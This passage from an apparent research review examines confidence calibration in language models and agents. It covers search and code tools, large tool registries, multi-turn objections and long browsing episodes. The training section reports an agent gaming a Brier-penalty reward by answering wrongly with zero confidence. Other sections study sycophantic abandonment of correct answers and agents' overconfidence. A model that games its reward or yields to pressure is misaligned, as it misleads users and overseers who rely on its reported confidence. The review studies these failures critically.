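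On MATH-500, prompting the model to use code lowered its confidence in wrong answers by 6 points, but also lowered its accuracy by 15 points. By the same rough estimate, the overconfidence gap grew from about 34 points to 43. The agent became both more accurate and less confident when wrong only after training.

### Whether a tool reveals its own failures

The paper attributes the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the results usually share words with the query. The agent may then take the results as support simply because they exist, or assume that searching was enough of a check. Running code doesn't reveal every failure either, since a program can finish without errors and still give a wrong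 answer.

This account is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The tool and the task changed together, so the results for factual questions and mathematics may differ for other reasons. Without tools, confidence in wrong answers was 86% to 88% on the factual questions but already about 97% in mathematics, where it had little room to rise. The researchers also didn't report whether confidence fell after an error message. A direct test would keep the questions the same and either hide the error messages from a code agent or have a search engine return a message that it had found nothing relevant.

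The results with fixed passages support part of the explanation, since adding irrelevant passages to a useful one raised confidence. But confidence usually fell when an irrelevant document replaced the evidence, so missing evidence can lower a model's confidence even without an error message.

Search agents can be overconfident and still be right more often when they state higher confidence. *BrowseConf* (2025) recorded models' stated confidence on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30.5% of the questions correctly. When its confidence was 90% to 94%, its accuracy was 53.3%, the highest of the models tested. Accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the average when confidence was above 95%. *BrowseConf* didn't test the models without search, so its results can't show whether searching caused the overconfidence.

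### Training search agents to report doubt

Xuan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by including confidence in the training reward. An earlier method subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - \lambda\,(q - y)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an answer given with zero confidence earns zero whether it is correct or wrong. An agent can therefore avoid any penalty by answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. The 3-billion-parameter agent apparently learned to do this. Its ECE on NQ fell to 0.091 and its AUROC rose to 0.941, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

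The new reward separates correct from wrong answers:

$$R = y\left[1 + \beta_1\left(1 - (1-q)^2\right)\right] - (1-y)\,\beta_2\,q^2$$

Every correct answer now earns at least 1, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much confidence matters. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the confidence with the highest expected reward is

$$q^* = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

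which equals $p$ when the two constants are equal. Unequal constants would reward the agent for stating a confidence that is too high or too low.

The researchers trained three models on NQ and HotpotQA, with a local copy of Wikipedia as the search source. They then tested the models on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that the training didn't include.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
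|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.610 | 0.192 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 40.9% | 0.441 | 0.150 | 0.776 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% | 41.8% | 0.287 | 0.106 | 0.874 | 0.929 |

"Before" means ordinary search training, which rewarded correct answers but not calibration. The rise in AUROC is important because rescaling the old confidence values couldn't have produced it. The comparison with rescaling is weaker for ECE because the researchers fixed the strength of their rescaling method in advance instead of fitting it to labelled examples. A fitted version would probably have lowered ECE further.

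The trained agents may also have learned to report only confidences near 0% or 100%. For the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, ECE and the Brier score after training differ by no more than 0.003 on all three datasets. The two scores coincide when every confidence is either 0% or 100%, because each squared error is then also 0 or 1. Such an agent may separate good answers from bad ones quite well, but an operator can't make it more selective by raising the confidence threshold from 80% to 95%.

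Xuan and colleagues report that the calibration benefit carried over to a live web search service, with accuracy within one point of agents trained without the confidence reward. Live search also made the task much easier. The 3-billion-parameter agent without calibration training answered 76.2% of the SimpleQA-verified questions correctly, compared with 34.8% using the local Wikipedia copy. Its overconfidence gap with live search could therefore be at most 24 points, so a better search source can reduce overconfidence even if the agent's confidence doesn't change.

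For the mathematics tests, the researchers trained a separate code agent with the new reward. The results therefore show that the training method transfers, not that a search-trained agent's calibration does. The code agent's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the harder AIME 2024. Its AUROC on AIME 2024 rose from 0.489 to 0.548, so even the improved agent barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

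### Built-in search in commercial models

Small models may handle search results worse than large ones. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked two GPT-5 models and two Claude models 783 factual questions, with and without their built-in web search. The facts predated the models' training cutoffs, so search wasn't strictly necessary. Search raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points, but reported ECE rose for every model. For GPT-5, accuracy went from 75.5% to 90.7% and ECE from 0.10 to 0.17.

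The reported figures don't fit Kale's explanation that overconfidence caused the higher ECE. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9.3 points, even if it gives every answer 100% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search has a Brier score of 0.41 at 86.8% accuracy, but giving every answer 100% confidence would produce a score of only 0.13. Either these models gave very low confidence to many correct answers, or the figures contain an error and the study can't establish the direction of the change.

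The number of searches may help predict whether an answer is wrong. GPT-5 was right 92.4% of the time when it chose not to search, 85.2% after one search and 71.2% after two. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell from 77.7% after one search to 35.1% after two. The second search didn't necessarily cause the drop, since the models probably searched again because the question was hard or the first results were poor.

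### Forecasts with and without search

Forecasting tests search differently, because the model's answer is itself a probability. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model forecast each event at five points between the opening and closing of its market, with and without web search. The search tool returned only material from before the forecast date, and the models didn't see the market price.

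The study compares each model's Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{market}}}$$

A score of zero matches the market, and a positive score beats it. Search improved every model's average score across all events and dates, by 0.14 to 0.59. But it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and its effect varied greatly by subject.

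| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, with a skill of −0.005, but its skill fell to −0.484 with search. *TimeSeek* suggests that public web pages hold most of the relevant information on some subjects but not on others, though it doesn't test this explanation.

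Each subject had only 30 events, and the study gives no margins of error, so the small negative averages for politics and for science and technology could be due to chance. The skill score also magnifies differences where the market is already accurate, since it divides by the market's error. A worse Brier score could mean that search made the forecasts too extreme, which would be overconfidence, or that it moved moderate forecasts in the wrong direction.

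Claude Opus 4.5 forecast best with four to seven searches and worst with one to three. Its forecasts didn't steadily improve with more searching. The model chose how often to search, so the questions in these groups may differ considerably, and limiting the number of searches might not reproduce the pattern.

### Search as a way to match experts' confidence

The largest reported benefit of search is in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many of their statements with a confidence level, such as "medium" or "high". The researchers removed these labels from 300 sentences and asked models to choose among four levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%.

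More reasoning didn't have the same effect. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 41.7% of labels with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small amount and 35.7% with a 768-token reasoning limit. It also overstated the experts' confidence more as this limit rose from zero to a few hundred tokens.

This task measures whether a model can predict how confident climate scientists are, not how likely its own answer is to be right. A model could match most IPCC labels and still report 99% confidence in all its choices, right or wrong. The reports are also public, and each label comes directly after its sentence, so a search may have found the label itself. Lacombe and colleagues didn't test for this. Their result is good evidence that search can supply information about scientific uncertainty, but it doesn't contradict the finding that search raised a small model's confidence in its own mistakes.

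### Accuracy as the number of tools grows

A brief search found no study that varies the number of available tools and records the agent's confidence. Existing studies measure whether agents choose the right tool or finish the task.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, built a registry of 100 simulated tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The registry contained several kinds of distractor:

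- **Relevant but wrong:** a tool that creates an event when the task is to move one.
- **Premature:** a tool that updates an event before the agent has found its identifier.
- **Near-duplicate:** "search emails" beside "search email IDs".
- **Risky:** tools that send, delete or share something.
- **Unrelated:** tools for other work, such as payments or databases.

Four models worked through the tasks with different methods of choosing which tools to show at each step.

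| Tools shown | Average number per step | Tasks completed | Wrong tools chosen per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| All that could run at that point | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All on a shortest path to the goal | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next on that path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The results depend more on which tools the agent sees than on how many. Agents shown five tools chosen by keyword matching did worse than agents shown all 100, probably because the matching often removed the tool they needed. Agents shown one tool were nearly perfect, at least partly because the filter had already worked out the correct next step from a description of what each tool requires and produces, which left the model almost nothing to choose.

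With all 100 tools in the registry available, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. Haiku completed 94% when it saw only the next tool.

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in simulated versions of real applications such as Slack and Notion. Five models attempted 173 tasks, either with all 140 tools or with only the tools of the applications each task required. With fewer tools, the average score on intermediate checkpoints rose by 1.7 to 4.1 points for four models and fell by 0.6 points for GPT-5. A second score, based on the results of the agent's actions, improved for three of the five models.

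On that second measure, GPT-5's score rose from 29.3% to 46.2%, but the starting figure may be unusually low. In another experiment in the same paper, it rose from the same 29.3% to 39.2% when the researchers added irrelevant paragraphs to the context. Irrelevant paragraphs are unlikely to help that much, so chance variation could account for a good part of both gains.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter lists. A search method ranked 370 functions for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose exactly one from those it saw. When the right function was on the list, Claude chose it 87.1% of the time from lists of five and 93.1% of the time from lists that averaged about two. However, the shorter lists contained the right function for 76.9% of requests, compared with 84.2% for lists of five. Across all requests,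 Claude chose the right function 73.3% of the time from lists of five and 71.7% of the time from the shorter lists.

Those two choice rates also cover different requests, because the longer lists included the right function for more of the difficult ones. That difference would lower the choice rate for the longer lists even if list length had no effect. Repantis and colleagues cite other studies in which accuracy fell as the number of tools grew, including one that varied the number from 1 to 11,100.

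Access to even one tool can reduce accuracy. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics problems, most with distracting sentences added. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning alone and 76.6% with a calculator. The gap was larger on the original problems without distractors, where it solved 93.2% and 75.4%. On questions that required combining facts, where the model had four tools, accuracy with and without tools differed by less than one percentage point.

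To find the cause, the researchers added one part of the tool system at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini on the mathematics problems, the format of the instructions lowered the score by 4.0 points. Letting the model call a calculator that returned a meaningless placeholder lowered it by another 37.9, and making the calculator work raised it by 27.8. The researchers attribute the 37.9-point drop to the calling procedure, but some of it must come from the useless replies, since a model that relies on a calculator needs its results.

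### What the accuracy results imply for confidence

As with longer inputs, lower accuracy widens the overconfidence gap only if confidence falls by less, and AUROC can't be inferred from the drop in accuracy. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rates, an agent that always reported 90% confidence would be overconfident by 42 percentage points when given all 100 tools and underconfident by 4 when given only the next correct tool. An agent that became less confident when it saw a long list of tools might show no such change.

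Confidence in a tool choice should also be treated separately from confidence in the task. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task with all 100 tools available, but chose an average of 1.10 wrong tools per task. Low confidence would have been justified for some of those choices, but not for the final result. The study counts a choice as wrong if it differs from a single intended sequence, so some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable alternatives.

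A short list of tools can also create false confidence. When Repantis and colleagues showed Claude only the top-ranked function, it always chose the right one if it was there, because it had no alternatives. But the right function was missing for 35% of requests, and Claude wasn't allowed to decline. In this setup, an agent whose confidence reflected only how clearly one option beat the others would be certain every time and wrong about a third of the time. Its confidence also has to account for the chance that no suitable tool is on the list.

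More tools usually also mean more text. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, agents used about 24,600 tokens per task with all the tools and 2,400 with one. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) mentions real setups in which tool descriptions take up more than 134,000 tokens. Unrelated text alone raised one model's ratings of its own solutions, so a change in confidence when tools are added could come from the extra length rather than the extra choices. Holding the token count fixed, for example by replacing tool descriptions with other text of the same length, would separate the two effects.

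*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) describes several ways to measure confidence in individual tool calls, including the probability of the least likely token in the call and agreement among repeated samples. To measure agreement, a program can treat two calls as the same if they use the same function with the same arguments, in any order. But it would count calls to two interchangeable tools as a disagreement, so near-duplicate tools could lower measured confidence even when either would work.

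The effect on confidence probably also depends on what the tool returns after a wrong choice. An update tool called without an event identifier will usually return an error, as a faulty program does. A search of the wrong mailbox may return a list of messages, which gives the agent no obvious reason for doubt. If the explanation in *The Confidence Dichotomy* is right, the agent should be more confident after the mistaken search than after the failed update, even when it chose from the same long list of tools in both cases.

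## Confidence over several turns of conversation

Over several turns, a model's confidence could change because the context is longer, because the user is pressing for a different answer, or because the context contains the model's earlier answers. A reply such as "Are you sure?" adds only a few tokens, but it bears directly on the model's answer, unlike unrelated text or a long list of tools. Most experiments on conversations change at least two of these three factors at once.

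### Calibration at each turn

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang et al.) measures calibration separately at each turn. Its metric, ECE@T, is ordinary ECE calculated only from the answers at turn $T$, so it excludes conversations that end earlier. Pooling all turns can hide high calibration error at a particular turn. With token probabilities as the confidence measure, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 26.4% at the second turn of trivia conversations, but 9.4% over all turns together.

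The researchers asked three models questions from three datasets and told them to answer in one to four words. A simulated user then objected, whether or not the answer was right. Each objection came at random from a list of eight, including "Are you certain about that?", an insult, and a suggestion of a different answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns. The table shows ECE on the trivia questions. MTCal is the researchers' own method, described below.

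| Model | Token probability: turn 1 | Token probability: turn 2 | Stated: turn 1 | Stated: turn 2 | MTCal: turn 1 | MTCal: turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 26.4% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1% | 33.4% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 7.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2% | 15.5% | 26.4% | 30.9% | 8.3% | 9.2% |

Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but confidence didn't fall accordingly. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where token confidence rose at the second turn, the answer had changed from right to wrong.

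Much of the increase in the calibration error of token confidence came from the conversation history. When the researchers recomputed the token probabilities of later answers as if each had directly followed the original question, Llama's ECE was 8.1% at the second turn and 9.4% at the fifth. This can't change whether an answer is right, so the history must have raised the token probabilities. This makes sense because an answer that has already appeared in the conversation is easy to predict, whether it is right or wrong. Operators with access to token probabilities could use the same method, but it would ignore any useful information the user had added since the question.

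Results after the second turn are harder to interpret. In every conversation that reached the fourth turn, the model had kept its answer after two objections, so the remaining questions were probably easier than average. The study also had no neutral replies, so even its second-turn results measure the effect of an objection rather than of an extra turn.

### Training a calibrator on conversations

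MTCal leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small two-layer network to read confidence from its activations. The researchers group the answers at each turn by token probability, and the share of correct answers in each group becomes the target for every answer in it. If $a_{i,t}$ is the target for conversation $i$ at turn $t$, $c_{i,t}$ is the network's estimate, $T_i$ is the number of turns and $N$ is the number of conversations, training minimises

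$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,\,t} \frac{(c_{i,t}-a_{i,t})^2}{N\,T_i}$$

With 800 training questions from each dataset, ECE stayed below 10% at each of the first two turns for every model and dataset. The targets had to be set separately for each turn, because pooling the turns gave Llama a second-turn ECE of 21.3% on trivia. A calibrator trained only on trivia worked nearly as well on the other two datasets.

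MTCal's confidence estimate can use the conversation history. In one example, Llama named Henry IV as the first Lancastrian king and kept that answer through two objections, while MTCal's confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. When Llama switched to Henry of Grosmont, confidence dropped to 0.44. An answer that a model keeps when challenged may well be more likely to be right, so some growth in confidence over a conversation can be justified.

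The study doesn't report AUROC, but the Brier scores suggest that MTCal improved calibration much more than discrimination. On NQ, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, MTCal's Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, while giving every answer 50% confidence would score 0.25. On science questions, Gemma's stated confidence had a worse ECE than MTCal (16.4% compared with 3.8%) but a better Brier score (0.107 compared with 0.122), so it must have separated right from wrong answers better.

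### The content of an objection and the length of the reply

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), each benchmark of sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in to the user) fixes the number of turns, the wording of the user's objections, and whether those objections name another answer, so its scores can't show which of these matters.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) varied what the user said after a model answered a short factual question. The user asked again, agreed, objected, or supplied a correct or wrong answer. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Tran also followed 81 answers from Qwen2.5 7B that were still wrong after the question was repeated once. Asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two of them and starting a new chat fixed none, but supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

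Different confidence measures moved in different directions in the same conversations. Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was level or rising. Token probabilities often rose. P(True) barely changed unless the user pushed a wrong answer. When the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, so a sharp drop could be a useful warning that a model has given in.

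In Tran's study, ECE after one user message fell for stated confidence, rose for token probabilities and hardly changed for P(True). The fall for stated confidence contrasts with the table above, where Qwen's ECE rose from 43.6% to 58.2%, possibly because Tran's users sometimes agreed or simply asked again, whereas every message in the other study was an objection.

Very short replies may also make objections look more harmful than they are. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models on multiple-choice questions and varied the maximum length of the reply. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and its accuracy changed by −1.3 points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gained 5.7 points. If $a$ is accuracy before the objection, $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected and $k$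 the share of right answers abandoned, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

An objection therefore does more harm when the model was usually right to begin with. Lee found that Qwen3-4B's confidence before the objection helped predict which right answers it would abandon, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the longer replies. But the model still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence. Lee didn't measure confidence after the objection. Zhang and colleagues limited replies to four words, so their second-turn ECE may be worse than if the models could reason before replying.

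### Neutral follow-up questions

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tried to remove user pressure. The hypothesis was that models become more confident as they build on their own answers. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in three conditions:

- **Single turn:** the model answered each question once.
- **Conversation:** the user added four neutral requests, such as asking for more detail or for the reasons behind the answer.
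- **Fresh contexts:** the model answered the same question five times, with no memory of its earlier attempts.

Mean confidence didn't grow as expected. From the first turn to the fifth, it fell by 3.2 points for Claude and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where confidence fell by 9.4 points. ECE changed differently in each model.

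| Model and condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude, fresh contexts | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini, fresh contexts | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
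| GPT-5.2, fresh contexts | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

These figures almost certainly reflect a measurement problem. A model in a fresh context can't see its earlier attempts, so it can't have learned from them when Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 on the second attempt. Harshavardhan nevertheless interprets the fall in fresh contexts as a natural improvement that conversation prevents. In conversation, the ECE of all three models drops at turns 2 and 4 and rises at turns 3 and 5, which no gradual effect would produce. The paper describes Gemini's ECE in conversation as flat despite these changes.

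The open-ended questions are a likely cause. Each model answered only 15 questions in the conversation condition, and five of these were open-ended, with no single correct answer. A model that was nearly certain of every answer, got the other ten right and received no credit for the open-ended ones would have an ECE of about 0.33, close to the first-turn figures. If the scoring gave credit for the open-ended answers or left them out, its ECE would fall almost to zero.

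The confidence figures are also doubtful. They supposedly come from a follow-up question about what the model is most and least confident of, but each conversation contains that question only once, at a random point after the first answer, so it is unclear how the study measured confidence at both the first and fifth turns. On factual and technical questions, confidence was already about 98% to 100% and could hardly rise. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against growth in confidence.

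### Remembering where a word came from

A model that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said may treat the guess as evidence. Psychologists call the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined "reality monitoring". Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability from human research. A model either received two words and copied the second, or received one word and made up a second. It then judged whether it had been given the second word or had made it up, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

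The researchers tested two versions each of Gemma 3 12B and 27B, along with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In the first experiment, the models made their judgement directly after each word pair. They always recognised their own words, and their confidence was higher for correct judgements across the 3,456 trials. Even in this experiment, however, the link between confidence and correctness depended on the format for Gemma 3 12B. It was strong when the whole task fitted in one turn, but when the same steps took several turns, confidence was higher for incorrect judgements.

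In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before the memory test. The 4,800 conversations produced 72,000 confidence ratings. Without feedback, accuracy was 76.3% for words the researchers had supplied and 38.5% for words the models had produced themselves, largely because the models tended to attribute words to an outside source.

Confidence no longer tracked accuracy overall. Within the same conversation, mean confidence in correct and wrong judgements differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. This average is near zero because it combines two small, opposite differences. Confidence was 0.06 points higher in correct judgements than in wrong ones without feedback, but 0.06 points lower when the researchers told the model after each judgement whether it was right.

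The delay seems to have damaged memory as well as confidence. Without feedback, most models could barely tell the two sources apart, so they had little information on which to base a useful confidence rating. Llama 3.3 70B is the main exception. With feedback in the shorter conversations, it distinguished the sources well, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.34. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence differing between the two sources, since the link between confidence and accuracy became stronger among supplied words alone.

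The researchers also left the maximum context length at the software's default. If that limit was shorter than some conversations, the early word pairs may have been missing when the test began. Because the ratings aren't probabilities, the researchers measured discrimination rather than ECE.

### Separating text, pressure and earlier answers

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model could already see its own answer when each objection arrived. Harshavardhan removed the objections, but the amount of text and the number of the model's own answers still increased together. In the work by Ranjan and colleagues, the delay added both text and more of the model's own words, and feedback was a further influence.

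*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of pressure separately from the effect of an earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt repeated each question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer.

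The researchers calculated confidence in the first choice from recalibrated token probabilities, then compared it with the confidence that Bayes' rule would justify. For example, if the model starts at 80% and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The table shows how far the model's confidence was above or below the justified level, in percentage points.

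| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Including its own answer in the prompt made the model overconfident by 21 points, although the answer added no evidence and barely changed the prompt's length. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by an average of 2.6 times the justified amount, which in the example would mean a fall of about 43 points instead of 17. When the prompt included both the answer and opposing advice, the two errors largely cancelled out, so a test that uses only such prompts could miss them.

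Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to change its choice only when the answer was presented as its own. In that case, it changed its choice 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model, the rates were 33.2% when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

These results help explain why persuasion can produce overconfidence. When there are only two options, a model that overreacts to an objection becomes underconfident in its old answer and overconfident in the other. If it then switches, it is overconfident in its new answer.

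Measuring the effect of an extra turn by itself requires a message that neither pressures the model nor gives it information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models clues to a hidden object or city, then replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). Stated confidence rose or fell by at most 5.3 points. P(True) was less stable. In the city game, it rose by 11.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5 72B, but in the object game it fell by 12.9 for Qwen2.5 7B.

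The researchers prefer a measure of whether the clues are sufficient to establish the answer. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, this measure fell from 14.3% to 3.0% after the empty exchange. They take the drop as a sign that the measure tracks evidence, but an exchange with no information should have left it unchanged. The empty exchanges were also only a few words long, so they don't show what happens after long unrelated turns like those that shortened reasoning in *Reasoning Shift*.

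Confidence also changed when the models received the same clues as a single summary instead of a dialogue, although accuracy stayed nearly the same. In the city game, switching to the summary lowered stated confidence from 87.3% to 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 80.6% to 87.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. Both models were right less than a fifth of the time, so the summary made the 8B model less overconfident and the 70B model more overconfident.

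## Confidence along long agent episodes

Most of the conversations tested so far ran for a few turns. A research agent may take dozens of steps, and a confidence rating made halfway through is partly a prediction about work the agent hasn't done yet. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded confidence at every step of such episodes. Confidence at the end separated successes from failures well, but for most of the episode it predicted the outcome barely better than chance.

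### Halfway and at the end

Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The agents could search Google, open web pages and make at most 80 tool calls per episode. The setup didn't compress the history, so earlier material stayed in the context. Each model attempted each question eight times.

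At every step, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four token-probability measures. To compare episodes of different lengths, they marked 11 evenly spaced points in each, from the first step to the last, and left out episodes with fewer than 11 steps. The table shows how well stated confidence at each point predicted the final outcome, averaged over the benchmarks.

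| Share of episode completed | Mean AUROC | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Even at 90%, the mean was below 0.70. The token-probability measures did worse than stated confidence throughout. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

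Calibration also improved towards the end. Mean confidence fell from 77.1% halfway through to 65.0% at the end, and ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The success rate was 30.8% at both points because every rating is scored against the outcome of its episode, so lower confidence accounts for the entire improvement. Each ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, which means confidence was too high across practically the whole scale. The expected decay of calibration over a long episode didn't appear here, although the agents were still overconfident by 34 points when they finished.

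Another result in the paper fits poorly with this fall in confidence. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the episode in successful episodes, and 6 points lower in failed ones. At a success rate of 31%, those changes nearly cancel, so mean confidence should have stayed about level instead of falling by 12 points. The two results may average over different sets of episodes, but Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The AUROC result is more reliable, since it appears in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

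### What the agents rated

With the main prompt, the ratings were estimates of how likely the current action was to retrieve information relevant to the current reasoning step, not of whether the episode would succeed. They could therefore be reasonable for each step and still predict the episode's outcome badly. The halfway ECE is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Li and colleagues checked this with two other prompts, using Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets. One asked the agent, before each tool call, for the probability that its current path would lead to the correct answer. The other asked for a similar estimate in a separate call to a model after each step. Both prompts produced weak predictions early on and much better ones near the end, so the wording of the main prompt can't fully explain the weak early AUROC, at least for this model. The check didn't include ECE, so the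 size of the overconfidence halfway through an episode remains uncertain.

Even these prompts elicit confidence in only the current path. An agent that would try another path if this one failed could correctly give its current path a 20% chance of success and still be likely to succeed by the end of the episode.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early predictions to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In their example, the agent has to identify Francis L. Bartels from the clues that he was a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

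| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Search for the same thing in other words | 65% |
| 3 | Switch: search for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switch: combine the Nobel Prize, the school and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Open the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
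| 7 | Open a page to confirm the answer | 95% |

The first two ratings apply to a search that the agent soon abandoned. The agent's confidence was lowest at step 4, just before it found the right person. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever confidence fell below 60% would have ended a successful episode one step too early.

A program looked for switches in approach by searching the episodes for 24 phrase patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". When checked against human labels, it almost never flagged a switch wrongly but missed about a quarter of the real ones. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp episodes, 70% of BrowseComp-zh episodes and 37% of Humanity's Last Exam episodes. BrowseComp episodes averaged 8.5 switches.

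In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Question difficulty doesn't explain the change. When the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how often the model solved them, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the episode, when the agent has more evidence, so confidence might improve there even without switching. The analysis doesn't separate the two explanations.

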